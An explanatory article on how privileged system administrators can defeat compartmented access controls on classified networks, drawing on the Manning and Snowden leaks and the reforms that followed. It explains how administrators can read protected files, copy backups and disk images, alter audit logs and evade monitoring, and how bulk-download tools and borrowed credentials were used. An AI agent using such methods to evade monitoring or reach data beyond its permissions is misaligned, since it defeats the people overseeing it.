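# Privileged system administrators as the weak point of compartmented intelligence networks

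## How compartments work on a computer network, and what an administrator can do

A system administrator installs, configures and maintains computer systems and holds the access rights to do so. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, which are bodies of classified information open only to people individually approved for them, whatever their clearance. This limits how much any one spy or leaker can take. But the administrators who run the shared computers have often been able to read material in every compartment. Several of the people behind large American leaks since 2010 worked in computer support, and the agencies have since tried to narrow what such staff can reach. Companies that train AI models face a similar problem, because a trained model is a set of files on servers that somebody has to run.

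### The rules on paper

Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified US information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. The finding of eligibility is commonly called a clearance. It follows a background check, usually lasts for years, and comes in levels (Confidential, Secret, Top Secret) that match the damage a disclosure could do.

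Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person may see only the information that their assigned duties require. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, whoever holds the information decides whether the person asking needs it for a lawful government task. If an analyst of North Korean shipping who has a Top Secret clearance asks for the file on an agent in Moscow, the officer who keeps the file should refuse.

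For each compartment, the agency decides in advance who may see the material and lists their names. Executive Order 13526 uses the term "special access program", and intelligence agencies call compartmented material about their sources and methods sensitive compartmented information, or SCI. Unless the president decides otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies can create a special access program. They can do so only if a statute requires it, or if the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary criteria for access would not protect it. The number of people with access must stay "reasonably small".

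When compartmented documents were on paper, they were kept in a safe. A custodian had the combination and the list of people allowed to read them, and readers signed for what they took out. The people who maintained the building needed to get near the safe but never inside it. A locksmith did need to get inside, but somebody could watch him work.

### The same rules on a network

American agencies keep classified computing on networks separate from the public internet. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, serves the military and diplomats for information classified up to Secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. It dates back to the Gulf War, when the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to send secure voice and video to the Pentagon. In late 2023 that agency's chief information officer, Doug Cossa,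 told a conference that JWICS had over a million users (Breaking Defense, 2023), though MeriTalk's report on another of his talks put the number at hundreds of thousands. Users now treat it as "the daily system", according to an official quoted by the Department of War. NSANet is the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Tens of thousands of people sign in to it in the morning at the agency's headquarters, according to *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

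Separate equipment and encryption keep a SIPRNet user off JWICS. Inside JWICS, though, many compartments can share the same servers, and the barrier between them is mostly software. The operating system, the program that controls a computer's files and other programs, stores an access list with each file or folder, showing which accounts and groups may read, change or delete it. A compartment typically corresponds to a group. When an analyst signs in with a smart card or password, the system checks the credential and attaches the analyst's groups to the session. When the analyst opens a file, the operating system compares those groups with the file's access list and allows or refuses access. On some classified systems, someone also has to assign a label to every file and user, and the system refuses a user whose label lacks the right compartment even if the access list would let them in.

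On a network, an access list replaces the safe and its custodian. The holder of the information, who was supposed to judge each request, now decides once, when adding a name to a group, or not at all if the folder is open to everyone on the network. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) concluded that leaving the decision to the holder had "become insufficient" now that so much classified information is digital. It noted that readers of compartmented intelligence share the duty, since they may acquire only what is essential to their jobs. Executive Order 13526 places competing demands on agencies. They must keep unauthorized people out of their automated systems, but also make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to everyone who qualifies, which shared folders and search engines do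 very well.

### What administrative rights allow

The access list restricts ordinary accounts, but an administrator has privileged access, meaning rights that ordinary users lack, such as changing settings, reading other users' files or altering logs. On Unix-like systems, the most powerful account, called root, traditionally bypasses the list. On Windows, an administrator can take ownership of a file and then rewrite its list. Either way, an administrator can read a compartment's files without its manager's approval. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that Edward Snowden, a contract administrator at the NSA, used his privileges to search other employees' network drives.

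An administrator can also gain access less directly, through user accounts. Large networks keep all their users and groups in one central directory, which the file servers rely on. Someone who administers the directory can reset an analyst's password and sign in as that analyst, create a new account, or add an existing one to a compartment's group. The file server then checks access correctly but lets the wrong person in, because its records show an approved reader.

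Copies are a third weak spot, and perhaps the one that fits the picture of a safe least well. An access list protects a file only while the operating system that enforces it is running. A backup contains the same documents, and anyone who loads it onto a different machine, under their own control, decides who reads them there. Many servers are also virtual machines, which means that software imitates a whole computer and several such imitations share one physical machine. The disk of each is itself a large file, called an image. An administrator of the physical machine can copy that file, and with it everything on the server inside, without having an account on that server. (Encryption changes this if the administrator does not hold the key.)

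A system automatically keeps audit logs of who signed in, which files they opened and which settings they changed. Investigators depend on these records, but an administrator can usually alter or erase the logs on a machine he or she runs. Careful organizations therefore send a copy immediately to a separate machine that other people control.

An administrator rarely needs all of these rights to defeat the compartments. A technician whose only right is to run backups may still have a copy of everything.

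### Why maintenance needed such rights

Most of these rights exist because routine jobs require them. A backup has to include every file, so the account that runs it must be able to read them all, including those its operator has no legitimate reason to open. Moving a department to a new server means copying all its folders with their access lists intact. If an analyst leaves and nobody else is on the list for her working files, only someone who can override the list can recover them. A patch, a correction to installed software, often replaces parts of the operating system, and a person who can replace those parts could in principle replace the part that checks the lists.

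The House Intelligence Committee describes an administrator at the NSA's Hawaii site in 2012 who moved large numbers of files between internal servers for other employees and patched servers that supported several field sites. Tools for downloading files in bulk were available on the classified networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them. Staffing also encourages broad access. A person on call alone at night has to be able to fix whatever breaks, and the easy solution is to give everyone on the rota rights over everything.

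When maintenance goes wrong, the agency notices at once. NSANet was offline on November 17, 2026 after what the NSA called "routine maintenance", according to the Associated Press report *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (ABC News, 2026). Matishak's sources described intermittent service rather than a full shutdown, and said officials staggered the arrival of staff to lighten the load. Excessive rights disrupt nothing until someone misuses them, so a manager choosing between a slower repair and a broader permission has every reason to grant the permission. That pressure is probably growing, because more patching means more privileged work. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said after the outage that AI now finds vulnerabilities so quickly that agencies and companies have to patch many systems at once.

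For a long time many separate teams did that work. *Intelligence communications systems migrate worldwide* (Bultman) describes the consolidation of the Air Force's JWICS systems, which individual commands and units used to own and operate. The combatant commands, the 11 headquarters that direct American forces by region or function, have likewise run their own everyday computing on SIPRNet and its unclassified counterpart, NIPRNet. The Pentagon has ordered a move to a single system, DoDNet, by the end of fiscal 2028. The move involves about 231,000 users and 200 sites, according to Harper (2026) in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*, and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which will run the system, is looking for a contractor to help. Fewer teams should mean fewer people with administrative rights, but each remaining administrator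 may have wider access unless the new system also divides those rights.

### Being able to read and being allowed to

These rights do not give an administrator permission to read the intelligence on the system. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General stated that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it, but do not need access to the intelligence on it. For example, an administrator can move a folder of a thousand reports without opening any of them.

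If the access lists are in order, the files an analyst can open are roughly the ones the analyst is allowed to read, because the system blocks most of the others. An administrator has a need to know almost nothing on the disks but can open nearly all of it, so the only barrier left is the administrator's willingness to obey the rule. Daily work can also make it unclear what the rule allows, since the quickest way to check whether a damaged document has been restored is to open it.

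A hypothetical agency might have 40 compartments of equal size, 200 analysts with access to two compartments each, and five administrators with rights over everything. The analysts hold 400 approvals in total, so an average of ten analysts can read each compartment, as can all five administrators. A disloyal administrator can expose all 40 compartments, while a disloyal analyst can expose two, or 5% of the total.

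If each of these 205 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being disloyal, a compartment read only by its ten analysts has about a 1.0% chance of containing at least one disloyal reader. Adding the five administrators raises this to about 1.5%, which the manager of a single compartment might well accept in exchange for working computers. The head of the agency has more reason to worry, because the administrators also create about a 0.5% chance, or one in 200, of losing every compartment. If only analysts had access, losing every compartment would take at least 20 disloyal analysts, one in each compartment, which is practically impossible at these odds.

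Drawing the compartments more finely does not help with this. Dividing the administrators' rights does, as the following variations on the example show.

| Arrangement | Analysts per compartment | Administrators per compartment | Share exposed by one analyst | Share exposed by one administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 compartments, all five administrators over everything | 10 | 5 | 5% | 100% |
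| 80 compartments, all five administrators over everything | 5 | 5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 40 compartments, two administrators for each | 10 | 2 | 5% | 40% |

With two administrators for each compartment, one works alone whenever the other is ill or asleep, and nobody can repair anything if both are away. Even at this staffing level, a single disloyal administrator exposes eight times as much as a disloyal analyst. The calculation overstates what an insider could take, because finding and copying material takes time. It also assumes that administrators and analysts are equally likely to become disloyal, which may not be true.

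### Watching what people do

An agency that leaves broad rights in place can still watch how people use them. User activity monitoring software records what people do on a system and flags unusual behavior, such as a payroll clerk opening several hundred reports on submarines. According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General, a central Air Force office is supposed to combine monitoring and audit data with information from counterintelligence, personnel, medical and other channels. An agency can also block removable disks for most users and rely on data transfer agents, who are authorized to use removable media to move data on or off a classified system.

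These safeguards are hard to apply to administrators, because administrators install the monitoring software, patch the server that stores the logs and maintain the settings that block the disks. Their ordinary work also looks suspicious. An analyst who copies 100,000 files in one night is almost certainly doing something wrong, but an administrator who does so may be moving a department to its new server.

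## Chelsea Manning on military networks, and the reforms of 2010 to 2013

Chelsea Manning, who gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to the website WikiLeaks in 2010, was an all-source intelligence analyst with an Army brigade in Iraq, not a system administrator. She was a junior soldier who combined reports from informants, intercepted communications and imagery into assessments for the commander. A contractor named Allen Milliman held the administrative rights on the analysts' computers. He confirmed this at a pretrial hearing in December 2011, according to Alexa O'Brien's *Transcript*, an unofficial record edited from an anonymous journalist's notes. Manning could read so much because the network's designers had opened large parts of it to every user. The government then designed new safeguards in response to what she had done with an ordinary account. It was still installing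 them when Edward Snowden, who was an administrator, began copying files at the NSA in July 2012.

### Sharing after September 2001

The 9/11 Commission found that agencies' failure to share information had crippled efforts to detect and prevent the attacks. Senator Collins (2011), in *Statement of Ranking Member Susan M. Collins*, repeated that finding at a Senate hearing on WikiLeaks and warned against a "knee-jerk retreat" from sharing. In the decade after the attacks, agencies had connected their databases so that analysts at one could search the others' holdings.

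Much of this happened on SIPRNet. By March 2011 it linked about 2,000 military locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 Department of Defense users, all with a Secret clearance, according to the *Joint Statement for the Record* by Pentagon officials Takai and Ferguson (2011). Each organization chose what to publish on the network, mostly as web pages, and a search returned links from any connected agency the searcher could access. The military also wanted officers to be able to quickly download data and carry it to other networks, including those of coalition partners. Officials at the hearing described this as a risk that had gone wrong, according to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011).

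Diplomats report to Washington in cables, formal messages that often contain candid assessments of conditions abroad. The State Department's older system automatically sends each cable to the agencies whose stated requirements it matches. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (Kennedy, 2011) reports that more than 65 agencies receive cables this way. The department's Net-Centric Diplomacy database instead kept cables in one place, where anyone on SIPRNet could search for them.

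Charlie Wisecarver, the State Department's former chief technology officer, described the origins of the diplomatic cable database at Manning's trial, Courthouse News reported. The Pentagon led the project because it wanted diplomatic reporting to reach soldiers in the field. The project began in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and became Net-Centric Diplomacy in 2006. Cables captioned SIPDIS, for SIPRNet distribution, went into the database. Wisecarver said 20,000 State Department employees could read them. The defense put the total across the government at a million or more, which he could not confirm. Marguerite Coffey, who led the department's review of its weaknesses after the leak, said she knew of no password on the database, according to O'Brien's *Transcript* of a June 2012 hearing.

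By adding the SIPDIS caption to a cable, a diplomat in Reykjavik could in effect decide that everyone on SIPRNet needed to know its contents. Sensitive messages could carry stricter captions, such as NODIS (no distribution). Manning told the court that under State Department guidance a cable with a restrictive caption could not also carry SIPDIS. If embassies followed the guidance, the most sensitive cables never reached the database, and an analyst with an ordinary account could not get them, though an administrator of the department's own cable system probably could have.

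Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, thought that after 2001 agencies should have decided which information to share before asking technical experts to remove the barriers between systems.

### What Manning copied

Manning sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, according to the Taipei Times (2013). The table shows the main items. The quantities come from ABC7's *Bradley Manning acquitted of aiding enemy in WikiLeaks case* (Manning used that first name until August 2013) and from the Army Court of Criminal Appeals opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *United States v. Private First Class Bradley E. Manning*. The methods and dates come from the statement Manning read to the court before her trial.

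| Material | Quantity | Where it was | How Manning copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan | More than 470,000 | Two military reporting databases | Exported a month at a time, late December 2009 to early January 2010 |
| State Department cables | About 250,000 | Net-Centric Diplomacy | Wget, March 28 to April 9, 2010 |
| Assessments of Guantanamo detainees | About 700 | US Southern Command files | Wget, March 7, 2010 |
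| Video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad | One | The brigade's shared drive | Copied to disc, February 15, 2010 |

Wget, which Snowden later used at the NSA, is a free program that automatically saves the contents of a list of web addresses. Manning downloaded it on an unclassified laptop, moved it to her SIPRNet workstation on a disc and ran it from her own user folder. David Shaver, the Army's lead forensic examiner, found more than 149,000 connections to the server in a single day, an average of about 1.7 per second. When the judge asked whether a person could do that without software, Shaver said a really dedicated one might, but it would take a lot of clicking.

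The program mattered a great deal for the cables. Saving 250,000 of them by hand, at 30 seconds each, would have taken almost 2,100 hours, or about 174 of the unit's 12-hour shifts, and Manning had roughly 130 days between learning of the database and losing her access to the building. The program made no difference to the incident reports, which were about two-thirds of the total. Manning used them daily in her work, had unlimited access to their databases, and exported them in the background over a couple of weeks. She said she had meant them as a backup for the section and decided only later to release them.

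Manning carried everything she took from SIPRNet out of the building on rewritable discs. On January 8, 2010, she took the disc containing the incident reports out in her trouser pocket, copied it to her own laptop in her quarters, and returned it to the conference room at the start of her next shift.

### The rules at the base

In late December 2009 Manning's section chief, Captain Steven Lim, emailed the analysts a link to Net-Centric Diplomacy and told them to use its cables in their work. Manning had joined a team that studied violent Shia groups in Iraq, but she read well beyond that subject. Captain Casey Fulton, one of her supervisors, testified that Manning had no work-related reason to research Iceland or the Guantanamo prison, or to pull the entire database for Afghanistan. Reading without a work-related reason did not necessarily break a rule, however. At the trial the judge, Colonel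 Denise Lind, asked Chief Warrant Officer Kyle Balonek whether anything prohibited an analyst from browsing SIPRNet in idle hours. "No, there is not," he answered, according to Frontline's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* (2013).

The evidence about installing programs was more mixed. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who ran the brigade's network, testified that soldiers had no authority to install software and that nobody had authorized Wget. SIPRNet users had to sign an acceptable use policy that prohibited unauthorized programs, but the brigade kept the signed forms for more than 2,000 users on paper and could not find Manning's or Cherepko's. Shaver and Chad Madaras, an analyst who shared a computer with Manning, testified in June 2013. *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013* (O'Brien, 2013) concludes that the defense established through their answers that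 no specific rule prohibited putting an executable program on the desktop, and that Wget does not need administrative rights to run.

Soldiers in the unit behaved as if there were no such rule. Officers considered the chat program mIRC essential, so soldiers ran it from their desktops, and Manning installed it for colleagues. Soldiers also kept music, films and games on the classified shared drive. Cherepko deleted the music whenever he saw it, but it kept reappearing.

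Milliman could have configured the machines to refuse new software but did not. He agreed when Manning's lawyer suggested that this was because he worked for the soldiers, not the other way around. He told soldiers that they could not install whatever they liked, but he had no power to discipline them. An Army general later admonished Cherepko in writing for failing to ensure that the brigade's network had proper security certification.

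Analysts burned discs as part of their job, so an analyst with a labeled disc of SIPRNet data appeared to be doing routine work. Fulton said they had to burn discs to share information with Iraqi forces, and Balonek described backup discs that kept the section working when heat and dust crashed the computers. Cherepko said that nothing in the system stopped a soldier from burning classified information to a disc, and that the unit relied on "trust that a soldier would not do that."

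### Whether the access was authorized

Manning admitted obtaining the cables and sending them to WikiLeaks, but denied exceeding her authorized access to the computer. Exceeding authorized access is an offense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed to deal with hacking. The act covers anyone who has permission to use a computer and uses it to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain."

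Prosecutors first argued that Manning broke the acceptable use policy by looking at the cables for an unauthorized purpose. Lind rejected that theory before the trial, ruling that the offense covers restrictions on access to information but not on its use. According to the 2016 defense appeal, *Manning Filed Brief*, the prosecution then argued that Manning had "bypassed the ordinary method of accessing information" by adding an unauthorized program, Wget, and harvesting the cables with it. Prosecutors also maintained that an analyst of Shia groups had no authority over such a wide range of cables.

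The defense answered that the tool Manning used was irrelevant because her clearance let her read all the cables. In a further appeal, *Supplement to Petition for Grant of Review* (2018), her lawyers stressed that Wget cannot get past a technical barrier and only downloads pages faster than a person can click on them. A State Department manager who had analyzed the firewall logs found no evidence that she had used any tool to defeat the firewall.

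Lind sided with the prosecution on the second theory. She held that restrictions on classified information can come from regulations, user agreements and commanders' policies as well as software, and can govern how users access it. On July 30, 2013, she convicted Manning of this offense and 19 others, including six under the Espionage Act, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. She sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017.

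The Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld Manning's computer fraud conviction on May 31, 2018. The opinion, available on FindLaw, relied partly on the word "so" in the statute, which the judges took to mean "in that manner." They concluded that Wget had let Manning bypass the State Department's portal and contact the server directly. They wrote that "this would present a different issue" if she had clicked through the portal for each of the 75 or so cables in the charge.

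The technical part of this reasoning is weak. A browser also contacts the server for every page it shows, and the portal had no password for Wget to get around, so the program mainly automated the clicking. The Supreme Court later read the same clause differently in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money. It held that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The cables were not off limits to Manning in any technical sense. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put something off limits, so her conviction might have survived under this reading, but it would have been harder to defend.

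Neither military court based Manning's conviction on the cables being off limits to an analyst in her post. A more careful soldier with the same account could have read them all without violating the rule she was convicted of breaking.

### Cutting off the database and the disc drives

WikiLeaks began publishing the Afghan reports in late July 2010 and the cables in late November. The State Department immediately cut SIPRNet's connection to Net-Centric Diplomacy and left the database available only on JWICS. Someone in Manning's position could no longer reach the cables, because although she held a clearance for compartmented intelligence, the main room where she worked had only SIPRNet and the unclassified network. The change reduced the number of people who could search the cables, but it did not restrict the administrators of the servers that held them.

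Kennedy also described a possible searchable index that would show a cable's subject line but not its text. Analysts who needed the full cable would ask for it through their own agency. A person would again have decided each request, and bulk copying by a reader would have been nearly impossible. In March 2011, the department was still only exploring the idea. In September 2012, two months after Snowden began copying, the State Department's deputy inspector general described progress on the database's weaknesses as "very slow."

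The secretary of defense commissioned two internal studies in August 2010. They found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had little ability to notice unusual behavior on its classified networks. Takai and Ferguson called blocking the removal of large amounts of data the "most expedient remedy." Technicians disabled disc writing through the Host Based Security System, centrally monitored security software on each workstation. Where that software was not yet running, they deleted the disc-burning program, changed the computer's settings or took out the drive.

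By March 2011 the department had done this on every SIPRNet machine except about 12%, which kept the ability to write for operational reasons. Even with only one machine for every four users, the exception would cover at least 12,000 computers. The exempt machines operated under strict controls, such as designated kiosks with two-person control, which requires two authorized people for a sensitive action.

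This reform would have hindered Manning the most, because every document she leaked from SIPRNet had passed through a disc drive. It was largely in place by July 2012. It hindered administrators much less, because they could usually reverse the block unless the drive had been removed. The Host Based Security System would report the change to the central point, but that helps only if someone other than the administrator who made the change is watching.

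### Monitoring and login cards

The Pentagon began installing the Host Based Security System in 2008, before Manning went to Iraq, and in March 2011 it expected to finish the installation on SIPRNet that June. The software recorded each machine's configuration and, on machines that could still write to removable media, every write. Those records would probably have revealed little about Manning, because everyone in the section burned discs.

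The NSA had developed a separate tool, the Audit Extraction Module, to search existing logs for suspicious events. A sensible threshold would catch an event like 149,000 connections from one workstation in a day. The Pentagon planned a pilot for the summer of 2011. But the module sent its reports to the network's operators, so an operator who was copying files could receive the warning about their own activity. Commercial monitoring products could do more, but Takai and Ferguson said they were expensive to run even on small networks, and the Army was only working on a pilot.

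The Pentagon also planned to issue smart cards to SIPRNet's 500,000 users by the end of 2012. Each card carries a cryptographic credential that proves who is logging in. Many SIPRNet sites had no access controls, and most of the others used passwords, which are hard to manage in the thousands. The cards would let every web server identify the person making a request and, eventually, check that person's role. Users were to log in with the cards by 2013, and all SIPRNet web servers were to require them by the middle of that year, so the system would have been incomplete in July 2012 even if the work had stayed on schedule.

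Cards would have tied Manning's downloads to her name, which might have deterred her, but they would not necessarily have kept her out. Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that role checks could stop a financial analyst from reading large amounts of intelligence, but that a general intelligence analyst "will still need to have access to enormous amounts of data." Manning was that kind of analyst. Cards also make it harder for administrators to borrow a colleague's identity, but an administrator can bypass the server's check by reading the files directly from its disk or from a backup.

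### Executive Order 13587 and the insider threat standards

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011. It made the head of each agency responsible for protecting classified information on the agency's networks, and it required each agency to run a program to detect insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access. The order also made the secretary of defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks across the government, including setting standards for other agencies, nine months before Snowden began copying the NSA's files.

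Much of the order formalized work already in progress. The official in charge of the government's information-sharing program said, in a statement quoted by the Markle Foundation, that it "supports, codifies, and accelerates ongoing work," including limits on removable media and better detection. Agencies now had to build in auditing of who looked at what, and new rules required two people to authorize any data download, according to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*. If strictly enforced, the download rule would have blocked the same part of Manning's route as the disc restrictions. For an administrator, the rule covers copying to removable media but not the right to read everything or to move it between servers.

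The order also created what became the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, and gave it a year to write minimum standards. The White House issued them on November 21, 2012, about six weeks late and four months after Snowden had begun copying files.

The standards required each agency to name a senior official for the program, train its employees, monitor what users did on every classified network, and combine the results with personnel, security and counterintelligence records. The last requirement addressed a failure of personnel reporting in Manning's unit. Fulton testified that after an incident between Manning and a sergeant in December 2009, somebody should have filed a derogatory report, the form that prompts a review of a soldier's clearance. Such a report can take effect immediately, and a soldier whose clearance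 is suspended loses access to classified information. If Manning's superiors had filed one and suspended her clearance that month, she would have lost access before she took the first disc out of the building in January.

Neither the order nor the standards contained separate requirements for system administrators, whom the standards treated like other users. The standards did entitle an agency's insider threat staff to see each person's level of network access, and they required agencies to limit who could see the monitoring methods and results. An agency could use that limit to prevent its administrators from seeing the records of their own activity, but it had to choose to do so and have the monitoring software running.

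### NSA Hawaii in July 2012

The NSA ran its own network, NSANet, so the Pentagon's progress on SIPRNet is weak evidence of how well the NSA's files were protected. In October 2013, current and former officials told Reuters that the NSA had not installed its latest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site before Snowden took a new post there that spring (Dawn, *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked*, 2013). The software was a response to an order Obama issued after WikiLeaks, according to Time's *NSA Didn't Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site*. If it was missing in the spring of 2013, it was almost certainly missing in July 2012, though the site may have had older tools.

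One official gave bandwidth as the main reason. The connection to Hawaii lacked the capacity to install the software comfortably and be sure that it worked, according to the Reuters passage quoted in emptywheel's *My name is US Bandwith, king of kings*. Monitoring software has to send its records elsewhere for analysis, and at a remote site already short of capacity, those records have to share the connection with intelligence traffic.

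Delays like Hawaii's were common. The intelligence agencies missed an October 1, 2013 deadline to have monitoring software fully in use and warned of further delays, as emptywheel's *The Spooks Will Never Have Their Software Self-Spying Working* recounts. The Pentagon expected to miss its own deadline too, again partly for lack of bandwidth. The NSA introduced a two-person rule specifically for its administrators only after Snowden's disclosures.

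## Edward Snowden at the NSA, 2012 to 2013

Snowden came to the NSA's Hawaii site at the end of March 2012 as a contract system administrator for Dell. A year later he became an analyst there for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and in May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong with a large collection of classified files, which he gave to journalists. He was an administrator for most of the time he was copying files, but he needed administrative rights for only some of them, because much of the material was on internal pages that any employee with the right clearance could read. The administrator job helped him at least as much by giving him a reason to copy files as by giving him those rights.

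### From administrator to analyst

Snowden had worked in computer support for the CIA, where he clashed repeatedly with his supervisors, according to the House Intelligence Committee. In March 2009 Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought that year, sponsored him for a job as an administrator. The NSA checked the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share, found nothing against him and approved him on April 7. The CIA's adverse entry about him appeared too late for that check, and the database did not alert the NSA. When Dell tried to move him to a CIA contract in September 2010, the CIA refused him access to its information because of the entry. A routine reinvestigation after that found nothing, but the investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors, and their only character references were his mother and girlfriend. Eighteen months after the CIA refused him access,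 he was an administrator on the NSA's classified network in Hawaii.

In Hawaii he worked in an underground bunker that most of the site's staff had just left for a new building. He managed SharePoint, Microsoft's software for internal websites and shared document libraries, and was the only employee of the site's Office of Information Sharing. In his memoir he called the job a step down, with duties he could perform in his sleep, and he wrote scripts to do much of the work. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a critical assessment on the weblog Electrospaces, compares his account with the committee's.

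In June 2012 a patch Snowden had installed crashed a group of servers and cut several NSA sites off from the network. A manager sent the administrators a sarcastic email asking who was responsible. Snowden replied to everyone, copying in the deputy head of the technical services directorate, and an NSA official reprimanded him. The House Intelligence Committee dates his mass downloading from July 12, about three weeks later, and plainly regards the quarrel as relevant. Snowden has said that he was already reading widely to find out whether the United States had a system of mass surveillance, and he could have had both motives.

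In September he took a test for a post in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. According to the committee, he found the test and its answers among the documents he had already copied. The unit offered him a job at about $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000. He first contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December and the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January.

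Snowden joined Booz Allen at the end of March 2013. Officials kept calling him a systems administrator, but his new title was "infrastructure analyst", as the South China Morning Post's *Edward Snowden's bland job title hid his real power* pointed out. He studied foreign networks and hackers for the center that helped defend American military networks, and he no longer maintained servers.

### Pages that every cleared employee could read

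Snowden began with DownThemAll! and Wget, a similar program that Manning had used on SIPRNet. Where an internal site numbered its pages in order, he wrote a short script to generate the list of addresses to download. The committee concluded that none of his methods required advanced computer skills. It also found that he took everything from the NSA's internal networks and from other agencies' classified web pages, rather than aiming the tools at programs affecting privacy.

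This route depended on the agencies having left a great deal open to his account. Two officials said in NPR's *Officials* (2013) that the leaked memoranda, presentations and court orders had all been in a file-sharing area of the NSA's intranet, where analysts could read and discuss them. One of the officials said that anyone with a Top Secret clearance and approval for compartmented information could get in.

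Snowden had said much the same on film in Hong Kong that June, when he gave Ewen MacAskill of The Guardian files about GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He said they came from an internal wiki "where anybody working intelligence can work on anything they want", according to Libroot's *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026). Snowden and the two NSA officials accusing him had little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement on this point is fairly strong evidence.

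Snowden's memoir describes a system he called Heartbeat, which the committee's declassified text does not mention. He had begun by hoarding material from "readboards", the digital bulletin boards where each NSA site posted its news. After a complaint that he had exceeded his storage quota, he proposed sharing the collection with his colleagues, and his boss approved an automated system to do it. Heartbeat continually searched NSANet, JWICS and the networks of the CIA and the FBI for new documents, and stored full copies in Hawaii. Its official purpose was to keep the Hawaii site supplied with information if it lost its cable to headquarters. Snowden wrote that "nearly all" of the documents he later disclosed reached him through Heartbeat.

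If that is right, Snowden's largest route to the documents was Heartbeat, a service his employer had authorized. It depended more on his post than on any special right to read. An analyst would have had trouble getting server space and permission to copy daily from other agencies' networks, whereas such a project suited the Office of Information Sharing. But according to *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* (2026), everyone at the site could use Heartbeat, so its documents were not limited to administrators.

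Nobody outside the government can properly check Snowden's account. Two redacted passages follow the committee's description of the download tools, and they may deal with Heartbeat. Snowden also has a reason to prefer this version, since taking documents from an approved service sounds better than searching colleagues' drives.

### Where he needed administrative rights

Each NSA employee had a personal network drive that other ordinary users could not browse. The committee found that Snowden went beyond the access his job required, using his administrator's privileges to search these drives and copy what interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people involved in deciding whether to hire him for a job, and he searched those for personnel files and records of promotion and hiring decisions. The government redacted the number of drives.

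This is the clearest case of privileged access defeating the need-to-know rule. But neither the committee nor Snowden has said publicly how many of the disclosed documents came from the drives. If his claim about Heartbeat is roughly true, only a small share did.

An administrator could also come across a compartment's secrets while doing his job, as Snowden explained in *Permanent Record* (2019). Software constantly checked the lower-security drives for "dirty words", labels on documents that did not belong there. When it found one, it alerted him, and he had to open the file to confirm that the alert was genuine before removing the file. One such file was a draft report from the NSA inspector general's office on STELLARWIND, the warrantless surveillance program that President Bush authorized after September 2001. Snowden thought that only a few dozen people in the world had permission to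 read it. He was supposed to glance at the report and delete it, but he read it to the end.

Someone in the inspector general's office saved the draft report in the wrong place, and the cleanup procedure then exposed it to Snowden, who was not on the compartment's access list. Snowden noted that anyone else who had read the report would have been easy to identify, because so few people had access. His account is the only source for the story, and the date is uncertain. In a 2019 interview he said it happened in Hawaii in 2012, although his memoir had suggested that it happened earlier, in Japan.

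### Colleagues' passwords

The committee found that Snowden asked several co-workers for their security credentials to obtain information "that they could access, but he could not," and misled them about his reasons. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned. In November 2013 Reuters had put the number of colleagues at up to 25. Snowden denied the accusation in an online chat in January 2014, writing that he "never stole any passwords" and had not tricked "an army of co-workers". His denial does not rule out that a few colleagues gave him their credentials willingly, and his memoir does not address the accusation.

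If the committee is right, even Snowden could not get some information on his own. He ran particular servers for one site, and the NSA kept other material on systems where he was an ordinary user or had no account. Access controls on those systems kept that material from him until a colleague let him through.

This route did not strictly require an administrator, since anyone can ask for a password. But people are used to giving computer staff what they need to fix a problem, and people in a secure building are used to trusting each other. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* quotes Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who told Reuters that a cleared employee is "presumed to be trustworthy" and that agencies were struggling with the idea that "the guy in the next cubicle may not be reliable".

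### What the analyst job added

The move to Booz Allen gave Snowden access that his administrative post had not. As an analyst he could use XKEYSCORE, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic. He told the South China Morning Post that the position also gave him lists of machines the NSA had hacked around the world, and that he had taken the job to get them. He later gave Barton Gellman of The Washington Post about 22,000 collection reports containing some 160,000 intercepted emails and instant messages. These came from more than 11,000 accounts, and nine out of ten account holders were not NSA targets.

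The intercepts were probably the most sensitive material Snowden took about individuals, and he got them through an analyst's ordinary access, as Manning did the incident reports from Iraq. An administrator of the systems that stored the intercepts might also have been able to reach them, but Snowden's administrator rights evidently did not extend that far, since he needed to change jobs to get them.

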